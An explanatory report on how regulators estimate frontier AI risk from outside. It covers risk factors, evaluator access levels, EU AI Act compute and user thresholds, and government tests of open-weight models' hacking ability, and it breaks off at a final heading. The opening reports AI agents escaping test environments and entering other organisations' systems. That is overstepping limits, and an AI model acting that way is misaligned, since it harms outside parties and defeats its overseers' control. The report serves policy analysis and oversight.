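# How regulators estimate frontier AI risk without access to developers' internal data

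## What does a regulator need to know about a frontier model, and what can it not see?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and its developer holds most of the evidence about how dangerous it is. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models working through long tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped closed test environments and got into other organisations' systems. On November 6 the European Commission's AI Office asked both companies how many such incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Both had already filed the incident reports that EU law requires, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, still had no overall view. She told the Portuguese newspaper ECO, in *Bruxelas volta a questionar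 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. In DN's account of the same briefing, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, she adds that the companies themselves sometimes seem unaware of what their agents are doing.

Other governments are in much the same position. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test, evaluate and monitor emerging risks, and about how well their precautions work. Much of that information is internal data, meaning evidence that only the developer holds. A public body that judges a model's risk without this data is making an outside estimate. The quality of that estimate depends on what goes into it, so it helps to separate risk into its parts first.

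### The parts of a risk

Safety engineers define risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, and to add up the products where harm can come about in several ways:

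Risk = sum over all harms of (probability × severity)

Those numbers depend on five things. Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get its best performance. Propensity is what it tends to do unprompted, such as exceeding the task it was given. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account bans that stop or limit harm. Exposure covers who uses the model, who would misuse it, and against what targets. Resilience is how well the affected people or systems cope.

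An invented example shows how these factors combine. Suppose criminals try 1,000 times a year to get a model's help with breaking into computer networks (exposure), and the safeguards fail in 5% of those attempts. The model's help turns 2% of the attempts that get through into break-ins that would otherwise have failed (capability), and each break-in costs the victim £1 million (resilience). The expected annual loss is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × £1 million = £1 million. Now suppose the regulator has good figures for everything except the safeguards' failure rate, which it knows only to be between 0.5% and 50%. Uncertainty about that one figure makes its estimate range from £100,000 to £10 million.

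That calculation leaves out propensity, because a person asked for the harm. Propensity matters a great deal in accidents like those of the summer, where the calculation starts from the number of tasks that agents carry out, the share in which they go beyond their instructions, and the damage they cause when they do.

Multiplying probability by severity also gives the same result, ten expected deaths, for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and for the certainty of ten, though few governments would treat the two alike. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence allows. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, accepts estimates in words ("moderate", "critical") as well as in probabilities or euros.

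| Component | Who holds the best evidence |
|---|---|
| Capability | The developer before release; a public body can come close if it gets the model and enough time |
| Propensity | The developer, from training and internal use, though with large gaps |
| Safeguards | The developer for their design and test results; nobody for their long-run performance |
| Exposure | The developer for who uses the model; security agencies for who might attack what |
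| Resilience | Public bodies and the operators of the systems at risk, such as banks and hospitals |

Most public discussion is about what models can do. Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations, and companies use the results to decide on safeguards and releases. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these evaluations measure capability, which is not enough alone to estimate risk. There is also little guidance on how to include the results in a wider risk calculation.

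Developers do not always know a model's true capability either. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, observed that researchers and users frequently find abilities that testing before release had missed. Better prompts, tools and scaffolds (software that lets a model plan and act in steps) can all raise a model's performance after its developer has finished testing it, often at low cost. A capability score is therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what the model can do, whoever produced it.

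A developer knows how safeguards such as its filters work and how they performed in tests, but many of these measures are new and have no sustained record in real use. Even a regulator with every internal document would therefore lack some of the evidence needed to judge them. Developers have no special knowledge of how quickly a hospital network recovers from an attack, or of which criminal groups are trying to acquire tools, and public bodies can know more than they do about these matters.

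### What sits inside the company

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the non-public information about a model into four groups. It is written for outside evaluators in general, but a regulator would want the same information.

Training data shows what a model could have learned. If a regulator knew how much material on dangerous pathogens had got past the developer's filters, it could focus its tests on that subject. Deployment configurations include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools the model can use and the design of its scaffold (the software built around the model). They help a tester tell whether a model did not answer a dangerous question because it could not or because its instructions forbade it.

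Evidence from a developer's internal evaluations varies widely in strength. The weakest form is a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI, for example, once told METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The strongest form is full reports and transcripts. An outsider could use them to see whether a low score reflected a real limit in the model or a weak test. They could also see whether the developer had tested the model only with its safeguards on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed them.

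The fourth group is information about safety mitigations: how filters perform, where their thresholds lie, and which weaknesses the company already knows about. This information would narrow the 0.5%-to-50% range in the example.

A regulator would also want usage records, which show where people use a model and for what, and therefore how many chances there are for harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe the public evidence on usage as limited, and say researchers often piece it together from voluntary reports, surveys and public registries. Anthropic and OpenAI have released some anonymised statistics, which help show broad patterns of use but would do little to help a regulator find a few dangerous users among millions.

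Developers often use their most advanced systems inside the company before releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. Outsiders know far less about how companies decide to deploy a model internally than about how they decide to release one. With records of internal use, a regulator would learn about new systems before their release and see harm that occurs without any customers, such as an agent escaping during a test.

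Companies guard this information for security as well as commercial reasons. Prompts that defeat a model's filters, for example, are useful to attackers as well as to testers trying to repair the filters. Even with modest technical access, a skilled outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to its outputs. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these dangers with confidentiality agreements, monitored access and the controls that other industries already use on auditors. That seems right for most documents, though a public body that holds such material becomes a target itself.

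### What developers publish about themselves

A self-assessment is a developer's own judgement of its model's risk. A regulator usually receives it as one of three kinds of document, which have different readers and address different questions.

A system card is public and normally appears when a model is released. It describes the intended uses, limitations and selected test results of one model or a small family of models. In a risk report, the company argues from capabilities and safeguards to a conclusion about how likely serious harm is and whether it finds that acceptable. The report may cover several models at once, including ones in internal use. Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories must prepare a model report for the AI Office, explaining how they assessed and reduced systemic risk (in the AI Act, large-scale risk arising from the most capable general-purpose models) and why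 they are going ahead with release.

For example, a system card might give a model's score on a hacking test, a risk report would explain why the company thinks the score is tolerable, and a model report would make the case to the authority that can object. In all three, the developer chooses the tests and writes the conclusions. Developers can keep much of this control even when they hire an outside firm. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early AI audits in which the developer picked the "external" assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and in some cases could block publication of bad results.

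### Three levels of access

An evaluator's access can fall anywhere between a company's published documents and its full records. Charnock and colleagues divide this range into three levels, according to how much of the model the evaluator can examine, how much information comes with it, and how much time the evaluator has.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
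| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also retrain the model on chosen data and see output probabilities and filter responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internal workings and its filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that hinge on the result |

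Each step up in access lets an evaluator do something that was impossible before. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who can only send prompts needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A tester who can see output probabilities can calculate how likely a given answer is without waiting for it to appear. Retraining on chosen data can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed, and in openly available models, white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed.

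AL1 provides more access than its name suggests. The evaluator gets the model before release, versions that have not been trained to refuse, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to switch filters off. The evaluator also gets the design and measured performance of the safety filters, which the same paper elsewhere counts as substantial information. In practice, evaluators have often had less than AL1 access. AISI (the UK government's testing body) and the evaluation group Apollo Research had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. When the paper appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried AL3's white-box access on a proprietary model. The paper relies on public information, so private arrangements may go further than it reports, and its matching of the levels to the Code's standards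 for "appropriate" access is its own interpretation.

A regulator "without internal data" is usually below AL1. If the developer has kept the model in-house or given it only to chosen partners, the regulator must rely on documents, other people's test results and inference. If the model is publicly available, the regulator can use the product as any customer can. Charnock and colleagues class this as no external access before deployment. They say it makes for poor measurement because the product's guardrails hide what the model could do without them, and limits on how many prompts an account can send may rule out a statistically sound result. Testing also starts only after the public has the model. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their trained parameters. A regulator can examine the internals of such a model without the developer's permission, although it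 will still know little about the training data or who is using the model.

### Who does the judging

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates the companies that provide general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information from them and, if their answers are not enough, to evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

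The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside a government department, tests models and advises ministers. It cannot compel developers to cooperate, so it relies on their agreement.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests by agreement. In May 2026 CAISI said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. That is deeper access than many regulators have, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the arrangement as voluntary and the centre as lacking permanent legal standing. Its independence is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes officials being asked to report informally to a White House office at what appears to be the same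 body, which it calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised its own voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. A month later the text was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

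Where the law has central banks supervise banks, they are regulators and can ask a bank how it would withstand an AI-aided attack, but their authority does not extend to AI developers. They depend on persuasion to get access to the model itself. In Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată*, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, calls for all institutions to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

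National security agencies test and advise, drawing on secret knowledge of attackers and their targets that neither developers nor civilian regulators have. In the United States, their experts can join CAISI's evaluations, some of which take place in classified settings, through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Legal power does not guarantee a regulator access to a model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that EU officials were still negotiating access to Mythos Preview in May 2026, although the AI Act was already law, while AISI had tested the model directly without any such law. The Commission has since begun building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely solely on the companies' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

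## Can a regulator tell from outside which models are powerful or widely used enough to matter?

Testing a model properly takes weeks of skilled work, so a regulator has to decide early which models to test. The EU AI Act bases that decision largely on how much computation went into training a model and how widely people use it. Developers know how much computation they used and much of how widely the model is used, but an outsider has to estimate both for a closed model, whose trained parameters the developer keeps to itself.

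### How the AI Act sorts models

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. They have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that computer chips perform. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites an estimate that this much computation costs about $7 million. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of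 crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the class.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the seven criteria it must take into account:

- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training
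- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training computation, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other capability tests, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its impact on the EU market due to its reach
- the number of registered end-users

The law presumes a high market impact once a company has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. On a plain reading, "made available" covers customers who could use the model but never do, so a large company could reach this threshold on the day of release. Reaching it satisfies only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission still has to consider the others.

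After a designation, the developer must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must then give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* sets out.

An outsider can see what kinds of input and output a model handles, and can benchmark any model it can access. For a closed model, the remaining criteria depend on figures that the developer may never publish.

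### Two ways to estimate training compute

With some knowledge of a model's design, an analyst can estimate its training compute from its size and the amount of data:

Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token during training, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so only the active parameters count.

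Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good model to practise on because Meta published so much about it. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This simple formula leaves out the computation used to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5% of the training involved texts of 131,000 tokens. When Erben and colleagues include such details, they get a total of 4.06 × 10²⁵, which differs from the simple formula's result by about 6%. The simple formula should therefore be accurate enough for an outsider who knows the two inputs.

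The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish.

Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Suppose that the training run lasted 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds. (The 70 days are an assumption, chosen so that a middling utilisation gives roughly the same answer as the other formula.) At full speed the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate then depends on the utilisation:

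| Utilisation | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 60% | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

So one unknown alone spreads the estimate over a factor of three. An outsider would probably not know the length of the run either. Large runs usually last two to four months, and if the regulator knew only that, its range would grow to between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶, a factor of six. It might also have to guess the number format. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess could double or halve the result.

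Even with a sixfold range, a regulator can tell that Llama is over the legal threshold, because the whole range lies above 10²⁵. For a training run a fifth as large, the same uncertainty would give a range of 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁵, and the regulator could not tell which side of the threshold the model was on. Rough estimates therefore work well for the biggest models but badly for those near the threshold.

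Developers' own estimates have to be much more accurate. The European Commission (2025) sets out both methods in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, and WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reports that companies can use either one if the result is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues think a developer also typically knows that it will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins, whereas an outsider may hear nothing until the model's release.

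A regulator can use each method to check the other. For 23 models whose developers had published the inputs, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures, and would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that something is wrong. They acknowledge that a developer could still pass by inventing a consistent set of inputs, because the regulator would only be comparing the company's own numbers with each other.

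### What outsiders can find out about a closed model

| Input | What an outsider can usually learn |
|---|---|
| Chips a company uses in total | A fair estimate, from power figures, financial filings and data-centre analysis |
| Peak speed of each chip | The manufacturer's published figure, if the type of chip and the number format are known |
| Chips used for one training run | Occasional company statements or press reports |
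| Length of the run | Occasional reports; otherwise an assumption of two to four months |
| Utilisation | An assumption of 20% to 60% |
| Active parameters | Guesswork |
| Training tokens | Guesswork |

Public information about chips is surprisingly good. Press reports say GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips, and xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers. It uses the companies' own power figures where they exist, and otherwise relies on financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres.

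By this estimate, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five, at about 615,000.

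About 3,200 H100s running at 40% utilisation can perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is less than 0.2% of OpenAI's fleet and about 0.5% of SpaceXAI's. A regulator can therefore be confident, without seeing internal documents, that any of the five could cross the threshold many times a year.

It is much harder to work out how much of a company's computing power went to any one model. OpenAI used roughly half its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, and Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. No public record shows how much was left for any particular model.

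Outside estimates of training compute are hard to find for the closed frontier models of 2026. The ten entries that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* published between mid-September and mid-November 2026 covered chip shipments, total computing capacity and benchmark scores, but none estimated the training compute of a closed model.

In the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant guesses the size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos from the memory of the chips that probably run it. A model's parameters have to fit into that memory, so a developer is likely to design the model around it. The guess is perhaps 10 trillion parameters in total, with 800 billion active. Another participant doubts the assumed ratio of active to total parameters, since some openly available models activate only about one parameter in 30.

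If the guess about Mythos's total size is anywhere near right, the model is almost certainly above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. With 800 billion active parameters, it would pass the threshold after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens. With one parameter in 30 active, it would need about 5 trillion, still less than a third of what Meta used for Llama. A regulator can't tell how far above the threshold Mythos is without the number of training tokens, and should not put much weight on a forum comment in any case.

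The status of the largest developers is least in doubt. Smaller companies near the threshold, and any company that hides a training run, are harder to identify. Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to find them. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could report very large customers. A regulator could keep a map of big chip clusters, using satellite images and energy data if necessary, and employees could report violations through protected channels. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so EU officials would need help from other governments, and the legal authority to demand cloud companies' records is unclear.

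Erben and colleagues also propose using benchmark scores to estimate how much compute a model probably needed. This could expose a developer whose model performs far better than its declared compute suggests. It seems a roundabout way to sort models, though, because a regulator with good benchmark scores already has more direct evidence of capability and can use it under Annex XIII.

### Why compute has become a weaker guide to capability

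The threshold is based on the assumption that more training compute makes a model more capable, which is true on average. Among 231 language models, those with larger training runs were better at predicting the next token, which correlates with better overall results across many tasks. But compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task. This matters to a regulator worried about hacking or pathogens because a model can be average overall and very good at one of them.

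Developers have also found ways to improve models without adding much to the total training compute. After the main training run on text, they train the model further to follow instructions or to reason. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that one such stage for Llama used about 1% as much compute as the main run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training, which produced a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning.

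A regulator tracking a model's total training compute would not notice the improvements that use the least compute. The Allen Institute for AI tuned its 405-billion-parameter Tülu model on pairs of better and worse answers, using about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about one 80,000th of the compute that had gone into the original model. The model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

Models such as OpenAI's o1 pose a different problem because they reason at length before answering a question, and they often do better with more computation at that stage. A customer with a large budget may therefore get more out of a model than its developer did in testing. This computation doesn't add to training compute, so the model's position relative to the threshold stays the same. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of a threshold for developers, which is reasonable as an accounting rule but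 leaves the added capability uncounted.

Developers may also train a model on synthetic data, meaning material that another model has written. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission counts the computation used to generate this data. Erben and colleagues would generally leave it out, because a developer can reuse the same data for many models. They also point out that it is hard to count, since a model may write 100 answers so that the developer can keep one, and it is unclear whether the other 99 belong in the total. An outsider will seldom know that a developer has generated or discarded such data.

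More compute can also improve a model less than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

The number of models above the threshold keeps growing because developers have increased the compute in their leading models four- or fivefold every year. Kumar and Manning (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range for planning a staff budget.

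They recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and using it only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would give the AI Office a more manageable list, though perhaps only for a short time. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10²⁶ in its data was Grok-3, in February 2025, and on current trends there would be about 30 by the start of 2027. These counts include only publicly announced models whose compute someone can estimate.

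A higher threshold would also mean relying more on designation. Erben and colleagues accept this because the Commission can still designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. But the Commission would first have to notice the model, and would then need evidence about its capabilities or users. Compute is attractive to a regulator because it is available before that evidence. It still makes sense as a first filter for the largest training runs, as long as nobody treats a low figure as proof that a model is harmless.

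### Counting users from outside

The JRC also commissioned *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), which defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who only reads an article the chatbot wrote does not. If indirect contact counted, almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

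Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A model that slants its answers on a political question may have little effect on one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use it, even if it is not a frontier model. They do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they believe slower harms like this are almost certainly happening already.

Reach covers only a part of exposure. A hacking model with 50 customers has almost no reach and may still be very dangerous.

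Public signs of a model's popularity don't show how many people used it in a given month. Röttger and colleagues reject all the ones they consider for this reason, including downloads and "likes" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stars on the software site GitHub, Google searches, social media mentions, academic citations, forum threads and news coverage. The Commission would need to know when a model rises above a threshold and when it falls back below it.

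Download counts can't measure the use of closed models, which aren't downloaded. They are also unreliable for open-weight models, because a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, and automated software may download it a thousand times without anyone using it. Forum activity and social media mentions are easy to inflate.

Röttger and colleagues add that none of these measures can isolate users in the EU. That is slightly too sweeping, since Google publishes search trends by country. But search trends don't measure use directly, because many people who search for a model's name have just read about it in the news.

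Surveys come closer because the answers come directly from people, but Röttger and colleagues reject them for two reasons. First, the Act applies to models rather than products, and someone who uses ChatGPT rarely knows whether an answer came from gpt-4o-2024-08-06 or another version. Second, usage changes quickly, so the regulator would have to question a large, representative sample repeatedly, perhaps every month, which would be expensive.

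They conclude that accurate measurement requires companies to report their user numbers. Each month, every company that offers a model to more than a minimum number of people would report how many registered users had sent the model more than a set number of requests. For services that don't require registration, the company would count internet addresses instead. The regulator would then add up the figures for each model.

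The reports would have to come from other companies as well as the developer, since those companies often host a model or build it into their own products. A developer that sells access to software companies may see one customer account that serves 100,000 people, so even its internal data can greatly understate how many people use the model. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

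Their case for reporting is convincing for a formal decision about a particular model, but overstated for a rough estimate. They partly concede this when they say that surveys may give reasonable estimates of EU user numbers for products or families of models.

In a hypothetical survey of 10,000 people chosen at random from 360 million adults, 20% used a certain chatbot in the past month. That gives an estimate of 72 million users, with a sampling error of about 3 million either way. If the regulator doesn't know which model most of them used, and assumes only that a given model served between a tenth and nine-tenths of them, its estimate for that model runs from about 7 million to 67 million users. The range is wide, but all of it is above the level at which Röttger and colleagues suggest reach might become relevant, which is "millions of users".

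This method gives the regulator very little information about less popular products. If only 0.5% of the sample used the chatbot, the same steps would give a range of about 130,000 to 2.1 million users. Forgetful respondents and an imperfect sample would add further errors in both cases.

A rough estimate can also help with the Act's figure of 10,000 business users. OpenAI has around one billion users worldwide, according to Epoch AI. If even one in 100,000 of them were a registered business user in the EU, the company would reach 10,000. This estimate covers all of OpenAI's products together, so it could justify a closer look at the models behind them. The Commission would still need OpenAI's records to show which of those models the company had made available to 10,000 businesses.

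## What can a regulator learn by testing a model without the developer's help?

A public body can learn more by testing an open-weight model than a closed one. Officials can run an open-weight model on their own computers, choose its settings, retrain it and keep an unchanged copy of its weights (trained parameters). With a closed model, they can test only the public product.

### Testing open-weight models

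CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the same month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it. The centre used eight benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It compared the model with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and with four open-weight models, one from OpenAI and three from DeepSeek.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored highest on one mathematics test, with 93.1%, just ahead of GPT-5. It did much worse on tasks that required many steps and tools. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it solved 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5 and 49.5% for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. A regulator that had looked only at mathematics would have badly overestimated the model's hacking ability.

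In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. It ran the model on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
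| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
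| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the science tests, but scored far lower on hacking, program rewriting and abstract puzzles. DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model on the program-rewriting tasks in PortBench, because CAISI keeps them secret, or on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, because few outsiders have seen them.

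DeepSeek's published scores put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek claimed less in the text of its technical paper, placing the model about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, was a harder case because the testers started before they could download it. Moonshot put K3 online on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on July 23. It doesn't mention any help from Moonshot or explain how the testers accessed the model, but it does say that the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to some of their hacking tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight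 Models on Cyber?* says the institute would test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public, which suggests it did not have them in July. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released them.

One of the joint tests, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks, in stages. K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

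The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

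Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the assessment does not name the top US models. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the comparison. Even if the models were named, repeating it would be hard, because the testers switched off the US models' safeguards, which users of the public versions cannot do.

A regulator that has a model's weights can also test how retraining could change the model. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Once the weights are available, a regulator can check whether the reduction is real and whether retraining reverses it, as an attacker would try to do.

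### How CAISI turned scores into months

CAISI summarized its results on DeepSeek V4 Pro by saying that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. It combined the results using a method based on item response theory (IRT), which comes from exam design. The method treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. Averaging percentages would not have worked, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and not every model has been tested on every one.

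The simplest version of IRT, which CAISI chose, has one equation:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose that model A solves 60% of an easy set of tasks and model B solves 60% of a hard set. Neither has taken the other's test, so a regulator can't compare their scores directly. Model C has taken both, and solved 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. Its odds of success were 4 to 1 on the easy set and 2 to 3 on the hard set, so moving to the hard set divides the odds by six. Dividing model A's easy-set odds of 3 to 2 by six gives 1 to 4, so A would probably solve about 20% of the hard tasks, compared with B's 60%.

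CAISI made this kind of calculation for 35 models and 16 benchmarks at once. It looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. It gave equal weight to each of the five subject areas (hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within an area.

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. On this scale, if DeepSeek has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has a chance of about 76% and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

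The last step was to plot the ratings against release dates, with one trend line for the leading US models and another for the leading Chinese ones. The Chinese line is roughly eight months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro is consistent with this gap, since its rating is similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

A modest change in DeepSeek's rating would change its estimated lag a lot. If GPT-5 also stands at about 800, the best US models gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. At that pace, a rating of 900 for DeepSeek would have cut its estimated lag from eight months to about five. This calculation is rough because other models came out in between, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks, which the 30-point margin does not account for.

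### Criticism of the method

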